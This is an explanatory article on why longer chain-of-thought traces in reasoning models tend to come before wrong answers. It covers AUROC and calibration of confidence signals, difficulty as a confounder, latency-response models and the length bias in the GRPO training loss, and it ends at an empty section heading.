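# Why Chain-of-Thought Length Tracks Model Confidence

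## What trace length predicts and how this is measured

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Long traces end in wrong answers more often than short ones do. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) compared the lengths of traces before right and wrong answers on TriviaQA, a collection of short trivia questions. The reasoning model Skywork-OR1 wrote an average of 2,666 characters before a right answer and 4,601 before a wrong one. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from the same family, the averages were 755 and 886.

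Earlier in 2025, Alexandros Dimakis had already pointed out that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote more before wrong answers than before right ones. Devic and colleagues, at Apple, the University of Southern California and Stanford, wanted to know whether length distinguishes individual right and wrong answers well enough to serve as a warning, and if so, why.

### How models come to write long traces

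A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training. The relevant kind here is reasoning post-training, which teaches a model to write long traces.

One way to train a model to write reasoning traces is reinforcement learning. The model attempts questions with known answers, a program checks the results, and training makes the kinds of traces that led to right answers more likely. DeepSeek-R1's long traces come from this method. A cheaper method is distillation, in which developers train a second model to reproduce, token by token, traces written by a stronger "teacher" model. The distilled model isn't trained with the teacher's original reward or loss function, but it can still pick up the teacher's habits, including writing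 more before wrong answers.

### Other signals: stated confidence and token entropy

A confidence signal is any number computed from a model's output that helps predict whether the answer is correct. Trace length is one. The most obvious alternative is verbalized confidence, a phrase or a number that the model outputs when prompted to rate how sure it is.

A further family of signals uses the model's probabilities. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Token entropy measures how evenly that probability is spread:

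$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

Here v runs over the vocabulary, p(v) is the probability of token v, and the natural logarithm gives the entropy in units called nats. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Any of them could easily come next. The three terms are about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, so the entropy is about 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options. If the probabilities are instead 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the next token is almost certain and the entropy drops to about 0.11 nats.

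Scoring a whole trace requires combining the entropies of its tokens. Their sum grows with length because a longer trace has more terms to add, so *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses the average instead.

Entropy also requires access to the model's probabilities. *SELFDOUBT*, a 2026 conference paper on detecting failures from the text of a trace, points out that commercial reasoning services often withhold them. Measuring length requires only the trace. Stated confidence also works without probabilities, but it requires changing the prompt.

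### Scoring a signal by how well it ranks answers

The usual score for such a signal is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

A shorter trace counts as higher confidence. In an invented example with six answers, the four right ones have traces of 400, 700, 900 and 1,500 tokens, and the two wrong ones have traces of 800 and 2,000. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs to compare.

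| Right answer's trace | Against the wrong answer of 800 tokens | Against the wrong answer of 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | shorter | shorter |
| 700 tokens | shorter | shorter |
| 900 tokens | longer | shorter |
| 1,500 tokens | longer | shorter |

The right answer has the shorter trace in six of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75. A tied pair would count as half.

The score depends only on the order of the lengths, so doubling every length or taking logarithms leaves it at 0.75. This suits trace length, because a length of 900 tokens does not by itself imply any particular probability of being right. It also suits verbal phrases, because whether "almost certain" means 0.90 or 0.99 is a matter of convention, and a score that depended on that choice would partly measure the convention.

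However, AUROC does not measure calibration. A signal is well calibrated if its values match observed frequencies, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, with zero as the ideal.

A model's confidence reports can be well calibrated but rank its answers poorly, or the reverse. Devic and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 70% of the time. If it reports 0.7 for every answer, its calibration error is zero, but its reports don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it reports 0.6 for every right answer and 0.5 for every wrong one, its calibration error is 0.43 and its AUROC is a perfect 1. Their own data show a milder version of this on MediQ, a set of medical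 cases. Skywork-OR1 had a calibration error of 0.033 when it chose from verbal phrases and 0.208 when it gave numbers, but the numbers ranked its answers better, with an AUROC of 0.709 against 0.627. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found the same split on 842 questions, where stated confidence had about half the calibration error of a signal based on agreement among repeated answers, but also about half its power to separate right answers from wrong ones.

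Ranking is the better test for comparing signals, but acting on a signal also requires a cut-off, as in the rule "send every answer with a trace over 3,000 tokens to a human". A cut-off can fail on a new model even where the ranking holds up. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, combined six signals, including length, into one score, fitted it on one family of models and applied it to another. The AUROC stayed above 0.80 in five of six such transfers, but calibration transferred less well. A score fitted on Google's Gemma-3 models had a calibration error of 0.343 on the Olmo-3 models, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on Olmo-3 itself.

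### Two meanings of "confidence"

The claim that trace length tracks confidence can mean that length predicts whether the answer is correct, which could be true regardless of what happens inside the model. It can also mean that length correlates with the model's reported confidence in its answer.

There is good evidence that a model's stated confidence can differ from how likely it is to be correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. In a later step, which the first prompt did not mention, each model chose between giving its answer to a user and replying "I don't know". In four models without reasoning traces, ratings on a labelled scale predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. For a signal based on the probability of the chosen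 answer, the median difference was only 0.018. The gap for stated confidence also appeared in four reasoning models. Stated confidence seems closer to a readiness to stand by the answer than to an estimate of its truth.

Stated confidence does not closely match the model's internal probabilities either. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 30 models and found an average correlation of 0.135 on individual questions. Stated confidence also varies with the format of the request. When Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats, the rank correlations between formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes two possible sources of these reports, a direct readout of the token probabilities or a separate evaluation of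 the answer.

Even the wording of a trace is a poor guide to the model's probabilities. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) found that words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" in the trace went with a high probability on the final answer, the opposite of what a human reader would expect.

Nearly all the evidence on trace length concerns the first meaning. It shows that long traces are associated with wrong answers, but not that a model producing a long trace is in doubt.

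### What Devic and colleagues tested

The paper appeared in October 2025, and a workshop at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, later accepted it, according to Devic and colleagues on Apple's research site. All the models it studies descend from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Four of the reasoning models have 32 billion parameters (32B) and two have 7 billion (7B). Five of the six learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1 alone. The sixth, Skywork-OR1, started from one of the distilled models and then went through reinforcement learning.

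The questions came from ten datasets, with 1,000 from each. Most are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, including general exams such as MMLU and SuperGPQA, medical sets such as MedQA, and school science tests. TriviaQA and NonambigQA require a short free-form answer. FolkTexts instead describes a person from US census data and asks whether their income exceeds a threshold, which reasoning can't determine with certainty.

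Each model answered every question under three prompts. The first offered ten phrases for stating confidence, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The second asked for confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and the third asked for five best guesses with a confidence for each. A language model then judged whether the final answers were correct.

Each model answered each question once per prompt. Each AUROC therefore compares answers to different questions, so it cannot separate the effect of a hard question from that of a bad attempt. The main experiments also capped each output at 4,096 tokens. A trace that hit the cap before reaching an answer would be both long and wrong, which may make length look like a slightly better predictor of correctness than it is.

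### How well length did

The table gives each model's average AUROC over the ten datasets and three prompts, calculated from the results that Devic and colleagues list for each prompt. The last column shows the AUROC for the sum of the two signals.

| Model | Reasoning post-training | Stated confidence | Trace length | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 0.685 | 0.601 | 0.684 |
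| iw-SFT-32B | distillation, about 1,000 hard questions | 0.725 | 0.732 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | distillation, over 100,000 traces | 0.723 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.731 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | R1-Distill-32B plus reinforcement learning | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.756 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 0.614 | 0.566 | 0.622 |
| Nemotron-7B | distillation | 0.654 | 0.669 | 0.695 |
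| OpenThinker3-7B | distillation, 1.2 million traces | 0.607 | 0.622 | 0.649 |

In the two base models, length is not much better than guessing. In the four 32B reasoning models it averages 0.716, a rise of more than 11 points on the 100-point scale that Devic and colleagues use. Stated confidence rose far less, from 0.685 to an average of 0.718, and it fell slightly in OpenThinker3-7B. Length comes within 2 to 3 points of stated confidence in the six reasoning models. Devic and colleagues wrongly extend this to all models in their summary, but in the base models length trails by about 8 points at 32B and 5 at 7B. The comparison therefore supports a narrower claim, that reasoning post-training mostly improved length as a signal and brought it level with the confidence the models could already state.

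An AUROC of 0.72 is useful across many answers but weak evidence about any single one, because length misorders 28 of every 100 pairs of right and wrong answers. AUROC also varies widely around the averages. With the numeric prompt, OpenThinker2's trace length reached 0.841 on TriviaQA but only 0.584 on SuperGPQA, a hard dataset on which the model answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

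The signal persists when the prompt does not ask about confidence. Devic and colleagues also gave all six reasoning models except iw-SFT a prompt that requested only an answer. Length then scored 0.735 for OpenThinker2, compared with 0.738 under the numeric prompt, and its scores for the other four models changed by less than two points.

### Why the two signals work better together

To combine the signals, Devic and colleagues rescaled each to a mean of zero and a variance of one and added them, counting shorter traces as more confident. This requires no labelled answers. For the 32B reasoning models, the sum outperformed each signal alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Its average AUROC was 0.756, almost 4 points above either signal alone.

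Adding two signals helps only if they make different mistakes, as stated confidence and trace length do. Devic and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the two for each 32B model on each dataset. The correlations were all positive, but none was above roughly 0.7, where 1 would mean that both signals put the answers in the same order. Among OpenThinker2's answers with the same stated confidence, those with shorter traces were still more often right.

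Part of the gain may come from length breaking ties in stated confidence. Skywork-OR1 could choose any whole number from 0 to 100, but it used only multiples of five and favoured 85 and 95. Hundreds of answers therefore share the same stated confidence, which cannot rank them against each other. Their trace lengths are almost never equal, so length can help rank the answers within each group.

It is unclear how far these results generalize. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that some of them could be artefacts of how Alibaba trained Qwen. *SELFDOUBT* describes both length and stated confidence as inconsistent across models. Althoubi disputes that length becomes a strong signal only after reasoning post-training.

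### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for the gap is difficulty, since hard questions take more steps and produce more wrong answers. If difficulty were the only cause, length would not predict correctness among several answers to the same question.

Another explanation is that the training method causes the gap. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, divides each answer's loss by its length, which reduces the penalty for long wrong answers. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink or vanish in models trained without this division.

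Devic and colleagues favour an explanation based on forking tokens, the points in a trace where entropy tends to be high and the text could have gone another way. They suggest that a trace with many forking tokens is longer and less likely to reach a correct answer. If so, the number of forking tokens should predict errors even among traces of equal length.

The remaining explanation is that the model makes a mistake early in the trace and then writes at length, building on the mistake or trying to get around it. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes failures of this kind. If this explanation is right, the extra text should come after the first error, and the share of the trace spent on abandoned approaches should predict a wrong answer better than total length does. More than one of these explanations can be true of the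 same trace, since a model may well make its early mistake at a forking token in a hard question.

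## The view that length reflects problem difficulty

On this view, trace length and error are correlated because harder questions lead to both longer traces and more mistakes, not because either one causes the other.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this can happen. The solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. Suppose a model writes out every move and gets each one right 99.9% of the time. It completes the three-disk puzzle without a mistake 99% of the time, but the ten-disk puzzle only 36% of the time. Its ten-disk traces are the same length whether or not they contain a mistake.

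Real models show the same pattern of longer outputs and lower accuracy on harder problems. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on puzzles graded from trivial to hard for people. Average output grew from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens on the easiest grade to 20,000–61,000 on the hardest, while GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%.

Length may not keep growing with difficulty indefinitely. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave the reasoning models of early 2025 the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles in increasing sizes. Traces grew with puzzle size until accuracy was close to collapse, then shortened, although the models had plenty of tokens left.

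### How difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC

Suppose a model always writes 2,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 90% of them right, and always writes 8,000 tokens on hard questions and gets 30% of them right. Any two answers to the same question are then equally long, so length can't help predict which one is right.

Pooling all the questions gives a very different result. There are 120 right answers (90 easy, 30 hard) and 80 wrong ones (10 easy, 70 hard), which makes 9,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

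| Right answer to | Wrong answer to | Number of pairs | Shorter trace | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an easy question | a hard question | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | the right answer's | 6,300 |
| an easy question | an easy question | 90 × 10 = 900 | tie | 450 |
| a hard question | a hard question | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | tie | 1,050 |
| a hard question | an easy question | 30 × 10 = 300 | the wrong answer's | 0 |

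The AUROC is 7,800/9,600, or about 0.81. The average length is 3,500 tokens before a right answer and 7,250 before a wrong one. Difficulty is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two things move together.

If the model gets a share p of the easy questions right and a share q of the hard ones, the same count gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2\,(p+q)\,(2-p-q)}$$

The values of the two lengths don't affect the AUROC, since only their order matters. With p = 0.85 and q = 0.45, the AUROC is 0.72, about the average that Devic and colleagues found for length in their four 32B reasoning models. Real trace lengths overlap between easy and hard questions, so difficulty would have to vary more than this to produce the same score. Still, an AUROC of 0.72 across different questions is no evidence that anything besides difficulty contributes to it.

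### Difficulty for people, for models and for one model

Difficulty here means how hard a question is for the particular model answering it. The direct measure is that model's success rate over repeated attempts. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) proposes another measure, the shortest opening stretch of reasoning that lets the model answer correctly. Some earlier work measured difficulty by average trace length, which would make the argument circular.

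Many studies measure how difficult a question is for models in general or for people. They measure difficulty for models by the share of a group of models that fail the question, and difficulty for people by students' test results or response times.

These measures only partly agree. For two sets of competition mathematics problems, *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports rank correlations of 0.354 and 0.535 between the share of models that failed a problem and its difficulty label for people.

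In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) compared how difficult students found problems from the American Mathematics Competitions with how often one model, GPT-OSS-20B, solved them. The model wrote more on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so a long trace on these problems did not mean the model was more likely to fail. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that length reflects human difficulty rather than the model's chance of failure. But length also fell as the model's success rate rose, so their data don't fully separate the two.

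### Length and the share of other models that fail

Bao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that length follows difficulty for models in general. They ran eight models on 500 problems from each of two collections, E2H-AMC and HARP. For each model, they defined a problem's difficulty as the share of the other seven that got it wrong, so the model's own mistakes could not affect the measure.

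The rank correlation between solution length and difficulty, averaged over the eight models, was 0.489 on E2H-AMC and 0.573 on HARP. Average token entropy correlated much less with difficulty, at 0.262 and 0.236.

These correlations could arise just because hard problems produce more wrong answers, if wrong answers are longer for some unrelated reason. To test this, Bao and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the problems that each model had answered correctly. Length still correlated with difficulty, at 0.588 on E2H-AMC and 0.481 on HARP.

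The study provides limited evidence about reasoning models because only two of its eight models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, are reasoning models. Its averages mostly describe chat models writing out solutions. The correlations are also moderate, which leaves ample room for other influences on length, although the coarse measure of difficulty weakens any correlation. Difficulty is based on seven other models, so it can take only eight values.

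### Latency-Response Theory

Educational testing has long dealt with a similar problem. Item response theory estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty together from a table of right and wrong answers. Computerized tests also record how long each answer takes, and in 2007 the psychometrician Wim van der Linden combined answers and response times in a single framework. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, with trace length in place of response time.

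Their first equation gives the chance that model i answers question j correctly:

$$P(R_{ij}=1)=\Phi(a_j\theta_i+b_j)$$

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's easiness, so a smaller b means a harder question. The number a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. For a model with θ = 1 and a question with a = 1, the chance of a correct answer is 84% if b = 0 and 50% if b = −1.

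The second equation describes the length T of the trace:

$$\log T_{ij}\sim N(\omega_j-\varphi_j\tau_i,\;\lambda_j)$$

The logarithm of the length follows a normal distribution with mean ω − φτ and variance λ. Here ω is the typical log length for the question, τ is the model's "speed", and φ is how much speed matters on that question. If ω = 8 and φ = 0.5, a model of average speed (τ = 0) typically writes about 3,000 tokens, and a slower model (τ = −1) writes about 4,900.

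Another parameter, ρ, is the correlation between ability and speed across models. Xu and colleagues fitted the equations to more than 80 open-weight models on four sets of mathematics problems. Their estimate of ρ was strongly negative on all four sets and more negative on the harder ones, which means more capable models write longer traces. Including length also reduced the average error in predicting answers to unseen questions, from 0.269 to 0.183.

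This main result concerns differences between models, and it is the opposite of the pattern within a single model. A model that writes more than other models is probably better, whereas a model that writes more than it usually does is probably facing a hard question and is more likely to be wrong. Trace length is therefore a poor basis for choosing between answers from different models, even if it works well for answers from the same model.

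The evidence on difficulty is that ω, the typical length for a question, rose from the easier problem sets to the harder ones, except on AIME25, the hardest. Xu and colleagues suggest that AIME25 was too hard for most of these fairly small models, some of which gave short, wrong answers. This resembles the drop in length that Shojaee and colleagues saw on large puzzles.

The difficulty view is also an assumption of the equations. Once the model's ability and speed and the question's parameters are fixed, length and correctness are independent, as in the example with easy and hard questions. So if one model attempts the same question twice, the shorter attempt is no more likely to be right. Xu and colleagues did not test this assumption, and they acknowledge that some models may write long, mistaken traces on hard questions in a way their equations do not capture.

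### Mazes: length without extra work

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested whether length follows the amount of work a problem requires. To know that amount exactly, they used mazes solved by A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly extends the route with the lowest total of distance covered so far and estimated distance left. The number of operations it performs measures the maze's difficulty without relying on any person or model.

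Palod and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, from scratch on 500,000 mazes. It had about 380 million parameters. Each training example contained a maze, a log of every A* operation and the resulting path, so the network learned to write the log as its reasoning trace before giving a path. Wilson's algorithm generated all the training mazes.

The network found a correct path on 80% of new mazes of the same kind, and its trace lengths roughly matched those of A*. Palod and colleagues then gave it 100 grids with no walls, which require almost no search. It produced a valid path on only 5, and some traces reached the 32,000-token limit. On mazes from a different generator, trace length had no visible relation to the work A* needed. Palod and colleagues conclude that length depends on how close a problem is to the training data, not on how much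 computation it requires.

The result is evidence against the claim that long traces mean a question needs many steps, but it is much weaker evidence against the confounding argument. The empty grids were easy for A* but very hard for this network, which failed on 95 of them. Long traces still went with wrong answers, and a property of the question, its unfamiliarity, could explain both.

It is unclear whether unfamiliar questions have the same effect on large reasoning models. The maze network learned only by imitating logs, without pretraining on text or reinforcement learning, so its failure on empty grids may reflect very narrow training.

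### Human response times

Response times can be used to measure difficulty for people on a much wider range of tasks. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda et al., 2025) compares people's response times with the lengths of DeepSeek-R1's traces on seven kinds of reasoning task. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports the correlations from that study as 0.57 on average between questions within a task and 0.97 between tasks. Hu and Wang also tested two GPT-OSS models, which produced longer traces for arithmetic problems with three numbers than for problems with two. People also take longer to answer the problems with three numbers.

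Trace length does not always match human difficulty. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general relation between reasoning tokens and human response times in tasks with invented words. The match also depends on training. Hu and Wang cite an earlier result in which the average correlation was 0.64 for models trained by reinforcement learning and 0.34 for models distilled from them. Five of the six reasoning models that Devic and colleagues studied learned by distillation alone, so their trace lengths may follow human difficulty less closely than DeepSeek-R1's do.

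Shin, Buriek and Molybog (2026), in *m2sv*, asked models to use a map to work out which way a street photograph was facing. Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer traces for the photographs that took people longer. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on worked solutions raised its accuracy from 34% to 40%, but the traces it then wrote were short and nearly constant in length. At least on this task, a model can improve without writing more on harder questions.

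### When people and models fail at the same question

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data from de Varda and colleagues to see what happens once a question proves hard. The main test used H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. Trace length correlated modestly with human response time in five reasoning models (rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30). DeepSeek-V3 does not write a separate reasoning trace before its answer, so Wang used the length of its whole output and found a correlation of −0.05.

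On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas models' traces were about 26% longer when they failed than when they succeeded. Wang suggests that people often stop early when they see little prospect of progress, while models keep generating text. But some people persisted and still failed. In the slowest quarter of failed human attempts, the median number of changes to the grid was 79, compared with 16 in the fastest quarter.

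Trace length differed much more between puzzles than within them. Wang estimates that traces were about 3.4 times as long on puzzles that no model solved as on puzzles that every model solved. Difficulty therefore seems to account for most, though perhaps not all, of the length gap on H-ARC.

A set of intuitive reasoning questions gave similar results. A third task tested relational reasoning. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer in both groups, but each model made only five to eight errors on this task.

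The remaining 26% does not refute the difficulty view either. The data contain one answer per model for each puzzle, so the comparison is between one model's failure and another model's success. A puzzle that DeepSeek-R1 solves and QwQ-32B fails may be harder for QwQ-32B. Ruling this out requires several answers from the same model to the same question.

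## The view that the GRPO loss lengthens wrong answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train DeepSeek-R1, compares several answers to one question and divides each answer's loss by its length. On this view, dividing by length can train a model to write longer answers when it is wrong than when it is right, even among attempts at the same question.

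### How GRPO updates a model

For each training question, GRPO goes through four steps:

1. The model writes a group of G answers, often 8 or 16.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward R, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training code turns the rewards into advantages. An answer's advantage A is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
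4. The training code adjusts the model's parameters, which makes the tokens of answers with positive advantages more likely and the tokens of answers with negative advantages less likely.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, even if it belongs to a correct step in a wrong answer. In a group of four with two right answers, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. In a group of eight with one right answer, the advantage is +2.65 for the right answer and −0.38 for each wrong one.

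If the sampled answers to a question are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them, so any length bias in GRPO has to come from groups that mix right and wrong answers. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers per question on DeepScaleR-40K, a set of about 40,000 mathematics questions, and only 46.9% of the questions produced such a mix.

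The quantity that GRPO maximizes, called its objective, is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\underbrace{\frac{1}{|o_i|}}_{\text{length}}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters and |o| is the length of answer o in tokens. The ratio w is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. Clipping removes the incentive to move w outside a narrow range around 1, which keeps each update small. The original version also subtracts a penalty for moving far from a reference model, but many later versions omit this penalty. The loss is the negative of the objective.

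### What the division by length does

Suppose the training code uses each batch of answers for a single update, as Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) did in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. This is called on-policy training. At the moment of the update, the model is still the one that wrote the answers, so every w is 1 and clipping has no effect. The gradient, the direction in which the parameters move, is then

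$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\,\nabla\log\pi(o_i\mid q)\right]$$

where π(o|q) is the probability that the model writes the whole answer o to question q. The term ∇ log π points towards parameters that make the answer more likely. The number in front of it determines how hard the update pushes, and a negative number pushes the other way.

The policy gradient, the standard formula for raising a model's expected reward, multiplies the gradient of an answer's log-probability by the reward, often minus a baseline such as the group average. GRPO multiplies it by A/|o|, the advantage divided by the answer's length, so it acts as if that were the reward.

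Take a group of four with two right answers, of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, and two wrong answers of the same lengths.

| Answer | Advantage | Weight in GRPO (A/\|o\|) | Weight without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.00100 | +1 |
| right, 4,000 tokens | +1 | +0.00025 | +1 |
| wrong, 4,000 tokens | −1 | −0.00025 | −1 |
| wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.00100 | −1 |

GRPO therefore favors short right answers most, followed by long right answers, long wrong answers, and short wrong answers. Both wrong answers have negative weights, but GRPO discourages the short one four times as strongly, so over many updates the wrong answers that remain tend to be long.

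The GRPO loss can make length a confidence signal even without differences in difficulty. If the model at first writes short right, long right, short wrong and long wrong answers equally often, length has an AUROC of 0.5. If training changes the mix until 60% of right answers are short and 60% of wrong answers are long, the AUROC rises to 0.60.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer answer also has more terms in the sum, so the numerator grows along with the denominator. This is true of the objective's value. When every w is 1, an answer contributes exactly A, whatever its length. But the update follows the gradient, and the ordinary policy gradient also sums over all the tokens, without dividing by their number. Compared with that gradient, GRPO still gives the 4,000-token answer a quarter of the weight.

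### Training with and without the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argued that the loss could be part of the reason DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training. DeepSeek trained this model by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, and many researchers took the longer answers as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work.

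Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead of by length and drops the division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each method on questions from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks.

Answers lengthened as the reward rose under both methods. With GRPO, they kept lengthening after the reward began to level off, while with Dr. GRPO the growth stayed limited. Wrong answers on the benchmarks were substantially shorter after training with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO. The same continued growth under GRPO also appeared in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model given extra pretraining on mathematics.

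This is direct evidence that the loss affects the length of wrong answers, though it comes from small models. Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length. The comparison also does not show whether length still predicts correctness after Dr. GRPO, since wrong answers can become shorter and still be longer than right ones.

Liu and colleagues also measured DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 500 MATH questions. Its right answers averaged 4,965 characters and its wrong ones 8,206. For DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model it started from, the averages were 621 and 1,039. Reinforcement learning made both kinds of answer about eight times as long, but the ratio of wrong to right barely changed, from 1.67 to 1.65. A gap of about this relative size therefore existed before any GRPO training, and Liu and colleagues attribute it to harder questions. The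 comparison is imperfect because training corrected most of the base model's errors, so the two sets of wrong answers come from different questions. The averages also leave out answers that reached the length limit.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate bias, between questions rather than between answers. Bay and Yearick derive its size in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). When one of eight sampled answers is right, the question gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split question under GRPO, other things being equal, but only 44% without the division. GRPO thus puts relatively more weight on very easy and very hard questions. This can change which questions a model learns from, but it does not favour long or short answers to a given question.

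### The same division in PPO code

Dividing the loss by answer length predates GRPO. GRPO is a simplified form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from each point in an answer. PPO's published objective, as Liu and colleagues write it, sums the token losses without dividing by length. But they checked the PPO code in five open-source projects (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found that all five divide by answer length.

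They suspect that the division by length came from pretraining code. In pretraining, developers pack text into blocks of fixed length, so averaging over tokens divides by a constant, which is harmless. In reinforcement learning, the same line of code divides by a length that differs from answer to answer. A model described as trained with PPO may therefore have the same length bias as one trained with GRPO.

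### Other ways to average the loss

Newer methods combine the token losses differently. The table compares four of them on the same group of four answers, which total 10,000 tokens, and omits factors that all the answers share.

| Method | Divides an answer's summed loss by | Relative weight of a 1,000-token and a 4,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | its own length | 4 to 1 |
| DAPO | the number of tokens in the whole group | 1 to 1 |
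| Dr. GRPO | a constant | 1 to 1 |
| GSPO | its own length, through the probability ratio | 4 to 1, before clipping |

DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization) averages over all the tokens in the group, so each token counts equally whichever answer it belongs to. Some of the old preference remains because a longer answer increases the total that DAPO divides by, but the effect is small in a large group. Dr. GRPO removes the dependence entirely by dividing by a constant instead. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which uses Dr. GRPO to train a vision model, sets this constant to a fixed multiple of the maximum answer length.

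Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, point out a different effect of averaging over tokens, which is that the right answers in a group get total weight in proportion to their average length, and so do the wrong ones. If right answers average 2,000 tokens and wrong ones 4,000, the wrong answers get twice the total weight. Dr. GRPO shares this property because dividing by a constant doesn't change that ratio. GRPO does not, since it weights each answer equally before applying the advantage.

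Neither approach was clearly more accurate. Huang and colleagues trained two Qwen models on two sets of mathematics questions, giving four comparisons. Averaging per token reached the higher peak accuracy in three of them, but averaging per answer had the higher accuracy at the end of training in three. The largest difference at the end was 46.1% for averaging per answer against 43.5% for averaging per token. Their own method, which averages over tokens separately within the right and the wrong answers, finished first in three of the four. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another drawback of Dr. GRPO: its gradients vary more from one batch to the next. Developers therefore have practical reasons to keep GRPO's division, and reasoning models may continue to have its length bias.

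A model can write far more than it needs even without GRPO's division by answer length. Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with DAPO's averaging and no length penalty. The model averaged over 12,000 tokens on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and scored 19.5%. A version with a length penalty used about 6,600 tokens and scored 24.7%.

### Why GSPO can make answers shorter

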